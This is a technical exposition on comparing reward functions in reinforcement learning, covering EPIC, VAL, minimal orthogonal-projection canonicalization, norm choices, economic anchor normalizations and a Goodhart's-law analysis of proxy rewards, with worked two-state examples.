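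### EPIC as levelling in an imaginary environment

As the section on EPIC showed, EPIC's shaping potential is the value function of an agent that picks actions from D_A and teleports to random states from D_S. EPIC therefore subtracts a value function, as VAL does, but it uses this imaginary environment and does not average over S'. The two methods agree in the two-state world with a uniform policy because a random action there leads to either state with equal probability, and averaging over S' has no effect when each action has only one possible outcome. They would differ on the line of 100 cells, where an agent moves one cell at a time.

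This also explains why EPIC takes little computation. After a teleport, the future doesn't depend on where the agent came from, so a state's value is the average reward for one step from that state plus a constant.

After their proof, Skalse and colleagues remark that V^π could come from a different environment, designed to make it easy to compute. Such a value function still removes shaping, because shaping lowers V^π by Φ in any environment, but it does not remove S'-redistribution, which preserves expected rewards only under the real transition function. For example, if we apply VAL in the locked-door world but take the value function from the teleporting agent with uniform distributions, the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) gives −0.375 for staying in A, while the equivalent reward (0, 1, −8, 0) gives 0.625. Averaging the rewards over the real next states before computing the value function would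 not fix this, because the shaping terms would then contain averages of Φ from the real environment, which do not cancel along trajectories in the other environment.

Averaging over S' also makes the canonical reward specific to one environment. With the door open and a uniform policy, VAL gives 0.125 for choosing "go to A" in B and −0.125 for choosing "go to B", whatever happens next. If the door then locks, both actions lead back to B, and the original reward is the same for both. An agent trained on the canonical reward would still learn to choose "go to A". Leaving out the average avoids this problem because the rule then only adds shaping, but the rule also no longer removes S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transition function of the environment where the reward will be evaluated.

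### Anchors in economics

Economists have long made the same kind of choice when they use dynamic discrete choice models to infer people's payoffs from their decisions over time. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general form of their rules, which fixes a policy μ and a function g of the state and requires the average reward under μ to equal g(s) in every state s. Setting g to zero gives VAL's condition.

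If μ always takes the same action in a given state, the rule sets the reward of that "anchor" action to zero. Economists often choose doing nothing, keeping the status quo or taking an outside option as the anchor. In John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). The note calls setting the anchor's reward to zero a normalization, not a restriction, because it picks one reward from the class without ruling out any behaviour. If μ is uniform, the rewards of the actions in each state sum to zero.

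The same subtraction can recover a canonical reward from observed choices. Suppose an expert chooses actions at random but favours better ones, with probabilities given by the softmax model that is standard in this field. The logarithm of the probability p(a|s) is then

log p(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(S')] − V*(s)

where r is the expert's reward and V* is a value function that includes a bonus for randomness. The last two terms are shaping, averaged over next states, so the log-probabilities are themselves a reward equivalent to r. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the log-probabilities this way and then imposes the condition on μ to select a single reward. With g = 0, the result is the advantage function of μ under the reward log p.

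This makes it possible to derive the anchor rule's value function directly. The anchor action a₀ has zero reward, so the equation rearranges to

V*(s) = −log p(a₀|s) + γE[V*(S')], with S' drawn from τ(s,a₀)

So V* is the value of always taking the anchor action when its reward is −log p(a₀|s). One can find V* by evaluating that policy, without searching for an optimal one.

The function g need not be zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the example of measuring medical rewards relative to standard care. If hospital records contain patients' states and outcomes, and the average outcome of each state and action equals its reward, then the average outcome in each state gives g(s) for the doctors' own policy. The zero point then comes from data instead of convention. Specifying the policy's value function, h, is equivalent to setting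 g(s) = h(s) − γE[h(S')]. A fixed nonzero g makes the rule nonlinear, because the zero reward no longer maps to itself.

An economist modeling a bus operator can name a natural anchor policy, but in many reinforcement learning problems no policy stands out. Skalse and colleagues used the uniformly random policy in their experiments because its values are easy to estimate and it explores the environment by itself. Exploration matters because VAL needs values for the states that follow every action, including actions a deterministic policy would never take. Another option is to take the equivalent reward with the smallest norm, which doesn't require choosing a policy.

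### Estimating VAL in large environments

When there are finitely many states and the transition function is known, V^π is the solution of a set of linear equations, one per state. For larger problems, Skalse and colleagues describe a procedure that only needs samples of what the environment does:

1. Choose a policy, such as the uniformly random one, and never update it.
2. Let it act, and train a neural network to predict its value in each state. After a step from s to s' with reward r, the update moves the network's prediction for s towards r plus γ times its prediction for s'.
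3. For each transition under comparison, sample next states and average R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S').
4. Estimate the norms and the distance from a random sample of transitions.

For the L2 norm, the last step averages the squared canonical rewards and takes the square root. The sample average differs from the full sum by a factor that depends on the number of transitions, but dividing each reward by its norm cancels this factor. The procedure therefore also works with continuous states and actions, although the theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover only finite environments.

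### The Reacher test

Skalse and colleagues tried this procedure on Reacher, the simulated robot arm from the DARD experiments. A state consists of 11 numbers and an action of two. The true reward is minus the distance from the arm's tip to the target, minus a penalty for large actions. They compared it with four other rewards:

- the true reward with random potential shaping
- the true reward with a second, less important target, whose distance counts a fifth as much
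- a random linear function of the state, action and next state
- the negative of the true reward

They used a discount of 0.99, a uniformly random policy and a four-layer value network. To measure the distances, they sampled states and actions uniformly and took the next state from the simulator, which excluded impossible transitions.

| Reward | Estimated distance from the true reward | Correct distance |
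| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaped | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second target | 1.26 | Expected to be small |
| Random | 1.38 | Expected to be about 1.41 |
| Negative | 1.71 | 2 |

The order matches what the researchers expected, but a distance of 0.90 between equivalent rewards is a large error. That distance corresponds to a cosine of 0.60 between two canonical rewards that should be identical. Skalse and colleagues think the error arises because the estimate adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. They argue that this isn't a fundamental problem for ranking rewards.

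That explanation doesn't fit the negative reward, whose distance came out too small. Errors in the value networks could account for both results. If the errors for two rewards are unrelated, they make the canonical rewards look less related than they are, which pulls every distance towards 1.41. With a discount of 0.99, a value adds up the rewards of roughly 100 steps, so a 1% error in a value can be as large as the reward for one step. The error cancels only if it is nearly the same in s and s'.

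The ranking is also uncertain. The second-target reward should be similar to the true one, but its estimated distance from the true reward was only 0.12 smaller than a random reward's, and the researchers give no margin of error. The problem is not specific to Reacher, since the previous section described distance estimates of 1.32 and 0.67 for other pairs of equivalent rewards. The cause is probably the estimation rather than the formula, because VAL distances tracked regret better than EPIC or DARD distances in small random environments.

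### Does evaluating a policy defeat the purpose?

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo and colleagues object to VAL mainly because value functions take too much computation, which is also why SRRD does not use them. They argue that evaluating a policy is iterative and takes far more computation than the sampled averages of EPIC and DARD. Since direct comparison is supposed to avoid the computation needed to train agents, they call the use of value functions "somewhat contradictory".

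However, VAL needs the value function of only one policy, which can be chosen for convenience. Skalse and colleagues say that the method takes little computation whenever V^π takes little to approximate. How much this helps depends on the problem.

In a small environment, the objection is largely right for a single reward. Value iteration, a standard way to find an optimal policy, sweeps through all states repeatedly, and each sweep multiplies the bound on the remaining error by γ. Evaluating a fixed policy by the same method shrinks the bound at the same rate. With γ = 0.99, either needs about 459 sweeps to reduce the bound to 1% of its initial size. A sweep for a fixed policy takes less computation, because it can use transition probabilities already averaged over the policy's actions and doesn't need to compare actions.

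Using a fixed policy π saves more computation when there are many rewards to compare. The weights that turn rewards into values depend only on π and the environment, so a program can compute them once and apply them to every reward. With value iteration, the program has to start again for each reward, because each may have a different optimal policy.

In a large environment, training an agent also requires finding good behaviour, and the data change as the agent improves. Using a fixed policy π avoids both problems, and one set of its transitions can be used to estimate the value function for every reward. If π produced an existing log, that log can supply the transitions without any new runs. This matters in hospitals and self-driving cars, where Nyanhongo and colleagues note that learning a policy online may be unsafe. But each reward still needs its own fitted value function, and the Reacher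 results suggest that this fit is hard to get right. EPIC requires no fitting, and its estimated distance between two equivalent rewards in PointMass was below 0.001.

Adding up rewards for only k steps, instead of all future steps, takes less computation. Shaping then lowers the truncated value by Φ(s) minus γ^k times the average potential k steps ahead, so some shaping remains in the canonical reward. The shaping that SRRD leaves behind when transitions are missing has this form with k = 2. At γ = 0.7, γ² is 0.49, so about half of the potential's weight is gone after two steps. At γ = 0.99, γ² is still 0.98, so a two-step sum removes the shaping only if the potentials two steps ahead average to nearly the same number everywhere.

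## The smallest equivalent reward: orthogonal projection

Taking the smallest reward in each class avoids having to choose a policy, which VAL requires. Skalse and colleagues call a canonicalization minimal for a norm if no reward that differs from its output by potential shaping and S'-redistribution has a smaller norm.

The norms that matter here are weighted L2 norms. Each transition has a positive weight w, and the squared norm of a reward is

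‖R‖² = Σ w(s,a,s')·R(s,a,s')²

When all the weights equal 1, this is the ordinary L2 norm. Skalse and colleagues prove that every weighted L2 norm has exactly one minimal canonicalization.

### The proof

The norm comes from the inner product ⟨R,Q⟩ = Σ w·R·Q, and two rewards are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. Let Y be the subspace of harmless changes, and let X be the set of rewards orthogonal to everything in Y. Every reward R can be written in exactly one way as R_X + R_Y, with R_X in X and R_Y in Y. The canonicalization returns R_X.

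Every reward equivalent to R, ignoring scale, has the form R_X + F for some harmless F. Since R_X and F are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖R_X + F‖² = ‖R_X‖² + ‖F‖²

This is smallest exactly when F is zero, so R_X is the unique smallest reward in the class. The other requirements also hold, because R_X differs from R only by the harmless change R_Y, adding another harmless change to R alters only R_Y, and the split is linear. Geometrically, R_X is the point where the perpendicular from the origin meets the slice that contains R.

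The argument relies on Pythagoras' theorem, so it does not carry over to other norms. Under the L1 norm, for example, a class can have several smallest rewards, though this norm is useful for finding rewards that are easy to read.

### The equations for the potential

Suppose first that shaping is the only harmless change. Finding the smallest reward is then a least-squares problem with one unknown, Φ(x), for each state x. Raising Φ(x) slightly lowers the reward of every transition out of x and raises the reward of every transition into x by γ times as much. At the minimum these effects on the squared norm balance, so the smallest reward C satisfies

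Σ w·C over transitions leaving x = γ · Σ w·C over transitions entering x

for every state x. A transition from x to itself counts on both sides.

To solve for the potential, substitute C = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Let w(x,y) be the total weight of the transitions from x to y, w_out(x) and w_in(x) the total weights leaving and entering x, and r_out(x) and r_in(x) the corresponding weighted sums of R. The equation for x becomes

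[w_out(x) + γ²w_in(x)]·Φ(x) − γ Σ_y [w(x,y) + w(y,x)]·Φ(y) = r_out(x) − γr_in(x)

In the two-state world with equal weights, the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) gives

1.5Φ(A) − Φ(B) = 1

1.5Φ(B) − Φ(A) = −0.5

The solution is Φ(A) = 0.8 and Φ(B) = 0.2. This potential adds (−0.4, −0.7, 0.2, −0.1), so the smallest equivalent reward is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1). As a check, the two rewards for leaving A sum to −0.1, the two for entering A sum to −0.2, and the first sum is γ = 0.5 times the second, as required.

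| Rule | Canonical form of (0, 1, 0, 0) | Squared norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VAL, "never move" (no change) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| EPIC, D_S = (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.095, 0.855, 0.005, −0.045) | 0.742 |
| VAL, "switch every step" | (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3) | 0.556 |
| EPIC, uniform D_S | (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125) | 0.3125 |
| Minimal | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) | 0.30 |

No single policy makes VAL agree with the minimal rule on every reward, because the policy with value zero everywhere under the minimal reward depends on the original reward. For (0, 1, 0, 0), that policy stays in A with probability 3/7. For (0, 0, 1, 0), whose minimal reward is (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3, −0.4), it stays in A with probability 2/3.

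### With and without S'-redistribution

The full minimal canonicalization also removes S'-redistribution. It always gives impossible transitions a reward of 0, because S'-redistribution can set their rewards to any value and 0 is the smallest in magnitude.

In the locked-door world, where both actions in B lead back to B, the full version turns both (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −8, 0) into −0.36 for staying in A, 0.18 for going to B and 0.09 for either action in B. If the norm includes the impossible transition, the shaping-only version turns the first reward into (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and the second into (0.4, −1.3, −2.2, 3.1). These point in largely opposite directions, even though the two rewards agree on every possible transition. Leaving impossible transitions out of the norm fixes this case, but the shaping-only version still can't remove S'-redistribution between next states that are both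 possible.

The weights affect how the full version divides a reward between possible next states. Suppose an action leads to A nine times in ten and otherwise to B, and has an average reward of 2.6. Ignoring shaping, the smallest pair of rewards by the unweighted norm is about 2.85 for A and 0.32 for B. This norm counts both entries equally, but A's reward counts more toward the average, so the smallest pair puts most of the reward on A. If the weights are the transition probabilities, the smallest pair is 2.6 for both, which is the average that VAL uses.

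### Slanted and orthogonal projections

The outputs of any linear canonicalization form a flat surface that meets each slice exactly once. For the minimal rule, this surface is perpendicular to the slices. Skalse and colleagues point out that every other canonicalization is a non-orthogonal projection, so its surface meets the slices at a slant.

The same comparison applies to EPIC, although EPIC removes only shaping. Its canonical rewards average zero over the transitions leaving each state, with no condition on the transitions entering it. In the two-state world, EPIC with uniform D_S is not orthogonal under any choice of positive weights. It leaves the reward (0, 0, 1, −1) unchanged, but the inner product of this reward with the shaping term (−0.5, −1, 0.5, 0) is positive, since it equals half the weight of the transition BA.

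When all transitions have equal weight, including impossible ones, there is a simple formula that shows the difference. Let m(x) be the average reward for leaving x and n(x) the average reward for entering it. Up to a constant, EPIC's potential is m(x), while the minimal potential is

[m(x) − γn(x)]/(1 + γ²)

Jenner and colleagues show that orthogonal projection never increases the distance between two rewards, so it cannot increase the total error in a learned reward. EPIC's canonicalization can increase it. For example, with D_S = (0.9, 0.1), an error of 1 in the reward for staying in A changes EPIC's canonical reward by 1.37 in L2 norm, compared with 0.84 for the minimal canonical reward.

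Skalse and colleagues tested the shaping-only version, which they called MinimalPotential, in their experiment with random rewards. With L2 norms, its correlation with regret was 0.778, the same as EPIC's, compared with 0.856 for VAL. But this was a poor test of whether the slant matters, because m(x) and n(x) varied little between states. The environments had 32 states and four actions, so each was an average of 128 random entries. If the entries are independent, the formula above implies that the two canonical rewards typically differ by only about 8% of the rewards' standard deviation.

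The experiment left out the full minimal version, which Skalse and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive to compute". That seems too pessimistic for L2 norms in environments this small. A formula gives the best S'-redistribution for any given potential, which again leaves only one linear equation per state to solve. Other norms need a numerical search, and the search for MinimalPotential failed to converge with the L∞ norm (the largest absolute entry).

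### The weights matter

The minimal rule still requires a choice of weights. Suppose we weight each transition in the two-state world by the probability of drawing its two states independently from (0.9, 0.1), which gives weights of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The smallest equivalent of (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (−0.112, 0.668, 0.328, 0.108), with potentials of 0.224 for A and −0.216 for B. Staying in A has the largest weight, so the solution keeps that reward small and allows larger ones elsewhere.

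The weights also affect the distance between rewards. If we divide each canonical reward by its norm, the distance between (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) is 0.82 with equal weights and 0.39 with the skewed ones. EPIC's distance falls similarly.

Jenner and colleagues argue that equal weights are not a neutral choice when states are continuous, because a uniform density depends on how one describes the state. For example, a density that is uniform in the distance to a goal is not uniform in the logarithm of that distance. They therefore make the weights an explicit part of the definition.

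### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues reached the shaping-only version through an analogy with vector calculus. They treated states as the nodes of a graph and possible transitions as its edges. In the usual calculus on graphs, the gradient of a function Φ assigns the difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the edge from s to s'. Discounting the first term gives γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so potential shaping is a discounted gradient.

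Their analogue of curl compares two-step routes with the same start and end. In the two-state world, an agent can get from A to B in two steps by waiting in A first or by waiting in B afterwards. The difference in return is

(AA + 0.5·AB) − (AB + 0.5·BB) = −u/2

where u is the first of the two numbers that identified the slices in the first section. The routes from B to A give −v/2 in the same way. The curl of a gradient is zero, so shaping cannot change either number.

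Divergence measures the net flow out of a point. Jenner and colleagues define the discounted version by requiring it to have the same relation to the gradient as in ordinary calculus, where integration by parts connects the two:

⟨R, grad Φ⟩ = −⟨div R, Φ⟩

This leads to an explicit formula:

(div R)(s) = [Σ w·R over transitions leaving s − γ · Σ w·R over transitions entering s] / ν(s)

Here ν(s) is a positive weight for the state, which rescales the divergence but doesn't affect whether it is zero. With all weights equal to 1, the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) has a divergence of 1 at A and −0.5 at B, which are the right-hand sides of the equations solved above. Setting the divergence to zero gives the balance condition for the smallest reward, so the smallest reward in each shaping class is its only divergence-free one. Any reward therefore splits into a divergence-free part and a gradient, much as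 a vector field in three-dimensional space does under the Helmholtz decomposition.

In a finite graph, the divergence-free reward always exists and is unique, but more than one potential may lead to it. If γ = 1, adding a constant to the potential doesn't change the shaping. Jenner and colleagues prove that the potential is unique if γ is below 1 and every state lies on a loop. The difference Ψ between two potentials that give the same shaping satisfies Ψ(s) = γΨ(s') on every transition. Going around a loop of k steps gives Ψ(s) = γ^k·Ψ(s), so Ψ(s) = 0. For γ below 1, it is enough that every state has an outgoing transition, because a path can then continue until it enters a loop, where Ψ is zero, and the same equation makes Ψ zero at every earlier state on the path.

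In an infinite state space, a sequence of shaping terms may converge to a reward that is not a shaping term, and then some classes have no smallest member. Jenner and colleagues rule this out when γ is below 1 and the transition weights satisfy two conditions. The total weight of the transitions into or out of any set of states must not exceed a fixed multiple of the set's weight, and the weight of the transitions that stay within the set must be at least a fixed fraction of the set's weight. The second condition is demanding because it applies to arbitrarily small sets, so a robot that always moves at least a centimetre would violate it. Jenner and colleagues say that weaker conditions probably suffice.

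Unlike EPIC and DARD, this canonical form never evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, because the graph contains none. It also always stays in the same shaping class as the original reward, which DARD's does not always do. However, computing it requires the whole graph and solving for all states at once, whereas EPIC can estimate its canonical form one transition at a time.

### Directions that policies can reach

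The full minimal version also has a behavioural interpretation. A policy's occupancy measure lists the expected discounted number of times it makes each transition. As in the first section, the policy's score is linear in these numbers. For the two-state world with an equal chance of starting in A or B, the occupancy measures are as follows.

| Policy | AA | AB | BA | BB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
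| Never move | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to A and stay | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Switch every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. In this example, the polytope is a flat four-sided figure in four-dimensional space. Changing from "never move" to "go to B and stay" shifts the occupancy measure by (−1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and changing to "go to A and stay" shifts it by (0.5, 0, 0.5, −1). The difference between any two policies' occupancy measures is a linear combination of these two shifts.

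A change to the reward is harmless if it alters every policy's score by the same amount, that is, if it is orthogonal to every difference between two policies' occupancy measures. So with an unweighted norm, the space X in the proof consists exactly of the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. The minimal canonicalization keeps the part of a reward that lies along these directions and discards the rest. The canonical reward (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) is 0.6 times the first shift plus 0.4 times the second. It also points in the direction of the change in behaviour that raises the score fastest.

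### Goodhart's law and the angle between rewards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this geometry to explain why training on an imperfect reward can first help and then hurt. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They compare the true reward with the imperfect one, the proxy, by projecting both onto the directions that policies can reach and measuring the angle between the results. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way. (They describe the target of the projection as the span of the occupancy measures, but it has to be the space of their differences, since otherwise adding a constant to a reward could change the angle.)

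They model training as steepest ascent, which moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest. If the angle is below 90°, the true score rises too, until the path reaches the edge of the polytope. The path then has to follow the edge, and the proxy's component along the edge may point away from the true reward.

This can happen in the two-state world. Suppose going from A to B has reward 1 under both the true reward and the proxy, while going back has reward −0.4 under the true reward and −0.6 under the proxy. The projected rewards are only about 15° apart. Starting from the uniformly random policy, whose true score is 0.3, steepest ascent on the proxy first reaches a policy that always leaves A and returns from B with probability 3/7, with a true score of 0.553. Training then continues along the edge to the proxy's best policy, "go to B and stay", and the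 true score drops to 0.5. The best possible true score is 0.6, achieved by switching at every step.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true score can fall. Suppose the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. A step in occupancy space that makes an angle φ with the projected proxy can lower the true score only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy score gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy. In the example, this threshold is 0.10. The proxy score rises by 0.41 per unit in the first stretch and only 0.05 in the second, so training stops after the first stretch, at a true score of 0.553.

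In the paper's experiments on grids, trees and random environments, the true score dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to allow for every true reward within the angle θ, and the score under most of these would still have improved. It also requires an upper bound on θ, which is hard to obtain when the true reward is unknown.

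### Projection while learning a reward

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies rewards inferred from experts, measures the distance between whole classes of rewards by treating each class as a single point. It notes that the space of these points has the same structure as the orthogonal complement of the shaping terms. With an L2 norm, the distance between two classes is therefore the distance between their smallest members. Gleave and colleagues' NPEC searched for the nearest equivalent reward by gradient descent, but for this norm, solving the linear equations gives the potential directly.

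Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the projection inside the learning algorithm, which fits a reward to recorded trajectories from the same kind of noisy expert as in the previous section. Some changes to the reward, such as shaping or changes at unreachable states, do not affect the expert's behaviour, so demonstrations contain no information about them. But noise in a finite sample of trajectories can push the estimate in these directions, so the algorithm projects out that noise before fitting. When the environment is deterministic, the projection has no effect on the fit.

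The projection depends on the environment, and one algorithm uses this to choose where to observe the expert. It first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one expected to add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned equally transferable rewards from as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed.

The two-state world shows why a second environment helps. Suppose the reward depends on the state and the chosen action. The harmless changes form one plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards when the door out of B is open, and a different plane when it is locked. The two planes share only the changes that add the same constant to every reward, so enough demonstrations from both environments would determine the reward except for that constant.

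## Fixing the scale of a canonical reward

Linear canonicalizations leave differences in scale, which we can remove by dividing each canonical reward by its norm. A norm measures size. It is zero only for the zero reward, multiplying a reward by λ multiplies its norm by |λ|, and the norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the norms.

In the two-state world, the canonical rewards form a plane. Dividing each nonzero reward by its norm moves it along its ray from the origin to a closed curve around the origin, so every task except the zero reward becomes one point on this curve. Skalse and colleagues compare this to ordinary utility functions, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Setting the utility of a chosen outcome to 0 fixes the zero, and requiring the function to have norm 1 fixes the unit.

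### Why shaping has to go first

Suppose we divide by the L2 norm before canonicalizing. The reward (0, 1, 0, 0) has length 1, and its shaped version (0, 2, −2, −1) has length 3. EPIC with uniform D_S then gives two canonical rewards that point in the same direction but have lengths of 0.559 and 0.186. If we increase the potential Φ(B) = 2k, the length of the shaped reward grows in proportion to k, so its canonical form shrinks towards zero.

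Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC's canonical reward is at most four times as long as the original reward, if both lengths are averages over independent draws from D_S and D_A. The original can be longer than the canonical reward by any factor, because shaping can lengthen the original without changing its canonical reward.

S'-redistribution can distort the length in the same way, and EPIC doesn't remove it. In the locked-door world, both actions in B lead back to B, so the −8 in the reward (0, 0.01, −8, 0) belongs to an impossible transition, and the most an agent can gain is 0.01. But EPIC's canonical form has a length of about 4.5, almost all of it due to the −8. Dividing by that length leaves a gap of about 0.001 between the best and worst policies, compared with 0.89 for (0, 1, 0, 0).

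### EPIC's correlation as a distance

EPIC has no separate scaling step because the Pearson distance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If two canonical rewards have mean zero and length one, the Pearson distance between them is half their L2 distance.

To see this, let X and Y be the values of the two canonical rewards on a transition drawn from the coverage distribution D, and let ‖X‖ = √E[X²]. This is an L2 norm in which each transition's weight is its probability under D. When the means are zero, ‖X‖ is also the standard deviation of X, so the correlation is

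ρ = E[XY] / (‖X‖·‖Y‖)

The squared distance between the two scaled rewards is

E[(X/‖X‖ − Y/‖Y‖)²] = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

Half the distance is therefore √((1 − ρ)/2), the Pearson distance. The correlation is the cosine of the angle θ between the two rewards, so the Pearson distance equals sin(θ/2). The rewards (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have a correlation of 0.6 under uniform distributions. Their canonical forms are 53° apart, and the sine of half that angle is 0.45, the EPIC distance reported earlier.

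### When the averaging and coverage distributions differ

EPIC's canonical reward averages zero if the coverage distribution D draws the state and the next state independently from D_S and the action from D_A. Real transitions don't have this form, because the next state depends on the current one. In the grid tests by Gleave and colleagues, D_S was uniform, but D contained only moves the agent could make. In PointMaze, D_S came from the same transitions as D, but pairing states at random still gave a different distribution from the real pairs.

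A correlation subtracts the means but the L2 distance does not, so the two measures differ when the means are not zero. For the same two rewards, with D_S = (0.9, 0.1) and uniform coverage, the Pearson distance is 0.34 and half the L2 distance is 0.40.

Skalse and colleagues point out that using different distributions breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. For instance, the proof that EPIC limits regret relies on this identity. The identity is easy to restore by subtracting the mean over D from each canonical reward. The result is still a valid canonical reward, because subtracting a constant from every reward is a form of shaping. The Pearson distance is then exactly half the L2 distance between two such centred rewards.

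However, the proof also requires that canonicalization lengthen a reward by at most a factor of four, and centring does not restore that limit. In the locked-door world, with equal coverage of the three possible moves, the reward (0, 1, −16, 0) has length 0.58, while its centred canonical form has length 3.07, more than five times as much. The −16 on the impossible transition affects the canonical reward but does not count towards the length of the original.

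### Which norm?

The table gives the sizes of three rewards in the two-state world. The first three norms are applied to EPIC's canonical form with uniform D_S. The return range is the best policy's score minus the worst policy's score when the agent starts in A or B with equal chance.

| Norm | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 3, −1, 0) | What division makes equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
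| L1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Sum of absolute rewards |
| L2 | 0.559 | 1 | 1.414 | Root of the sum of squares |
| L∞ | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1 | Largest absolute reward |
| Return range, max J − min J | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | Gap between best and worst policy |

The relative size of the two rewards depends on the norm. The second is twice as large as the first by return range, but only a third larger by L∞. If we divide both by their L∞ norms, the second has a return range of 4 and the first 2.67, so the gap between the best and worst returns is 50% larger under the second.

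The L1 and L2 norms are easy to estimate from a random sample, because each is computed from an average over transitions. L2 gives more influence to large entries than L1 does. The L∞ norm depends only on the entry with the largest absolute value, which a sample can easily miss. In a learned reward, that entry may be the network's worst error.

Weighting a norm by transition probability leaves out impossible transitions. With VAL, the weights don't affect L1 or L2 comparisons. VAL's rewards don't depend on the next state, so the weighted and unweighted norms differ only by a constant factor.

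*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows any norm for scaling canonical rewards and uses the minimal L2 canonicalization in its own standard distance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) divides by the L2 norm and halves the final distance to keep it between 0 and 1. The halved distance between unrelated rewards should be about 0.71, because perpendicular rewards of length one are √2 apart, but the paper gives a distance close to 0.5 for almost all rewards.

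### The return range as a norm

Skalse and colleagues prove that the return range is a norm on canonical rewards if the canonicalization removes both shaping and S'-redistribution. The range is never negative. Multiplying a reward by λ multiplies every policy's score by λ and the range by |λ|. If λ is negative, the best and worst policies swap places. A policy's score under the sum of two rewards is the sum of its scores under each, so the best score under the sum is at most the sum of the two best scores. Similarly, the worst score is at least the sum of the two worst scores, so the range of the sum is at most the sum of the ranges.

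It remains to show that only the zero reward has a range of zero. If a canonical reward has a range of zero, all policies are equally good under it, as they are under the zero reward. By the theorem of Skalse and Abate, the two rewards then differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution. Canonical rewards that differ only in these ways are identical, so this reward is zero.

This last step does not work for every reward. The shaping term (0, 1, −2, −1) is not zero, but it lowers every policy's score by 1, so its range is zero. The step can also fail for EPIC's canonical rewards. In the locked-door world, (0, 0, −8, 0) becomes (1, −1, −3, 3). All policies still tie under this reward, so dividing by the range would mean dividing by zero.

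Shaping never changes the range, so for this norm we can compute the range from the original reward and divide by it before or after canonicalizing.

The range measures what an agent can gain or lose, which is usually what we care about. But computing it requires finding the best and worst policies for every reward, and the main reason for comparing rewards directly was to avoid that kind of search. The range also depends on where the agent starts. For (0, 1, 0, 0), the range is 4/3 if every episode starts in A and 2/3 if every episode starts in B.

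### How much the norm affects measured accuracy

In their experiment with small random environments, Skalse and colleagues tried different norms for the scaling step and for the distance computed afterward. The table shows how well some of these combinations correlated with regret. The weighted norms use transition probabilities as weights.

| Scaling | Distance | No canonicalization | EPIC | VAL |
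| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | L2 | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.146 |
| L1 | L1 | 0.597 | 0.814 | 0.873 |
| L2 | L2 | 0.618 | 0.778 | 0.856 |
| L∞ | L∞ | 0.555 | 0.554 | 0.756 |
| Weighted L1 | Weighted L1 | 0.598 | 0.830 | 0.873 |
| Weighted L2 | Weighted L2 | 0.615 | 0.823 | 0.856 |
| Weighted L∞ | L∞ | −0.046 | 0.052 | 0.816 |

Skipping the scaling step worsened the results most consistently. Without scaling, no combination had a correlation above 0.333, and canonicalizing made the results worse. The random rewards varied widely in scale, so the unscaled distances probably reflected scale more than behaviour.

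With VAL, switching from L2 to L1 raised the correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. The gain is small, and the reward pairs came from only 192 environments, so this is weak evidence that L1 is better in general. Skalse and colleagues call their results indicative rather than conclusive. They did not test scaling by the return range.

The fall in EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.052 is too large to be chance. Using L∞ for both normalization and distance lowers the correlation only to 0.554, so most of the fall comes from using mismatched norms. Most transitions in these environments almost never happen. They have little effect on the weighted norm but full weight in the unweighted distance. A reward with small values on possible transitions and large values on impossible ones is therefore divided by a small number, and the large, irrelevant values dominate the distance.

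The VAL results support this explanation. VAL averages over next states, which leaves no separate values on impossible transitions, and it still reaches a correlation of 0.816 with the mismatched pair. Without the averaging, the correlation falls to 0.024. However, the version without averaging also produced the highest correlation in the experiment, 0.876, using L1 for scaling and weighted L1 for the distance. Averaging therefore matters more for protecting against a bad choice of norm than for getting the best result.

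### Rewards that are zero or nearly zero

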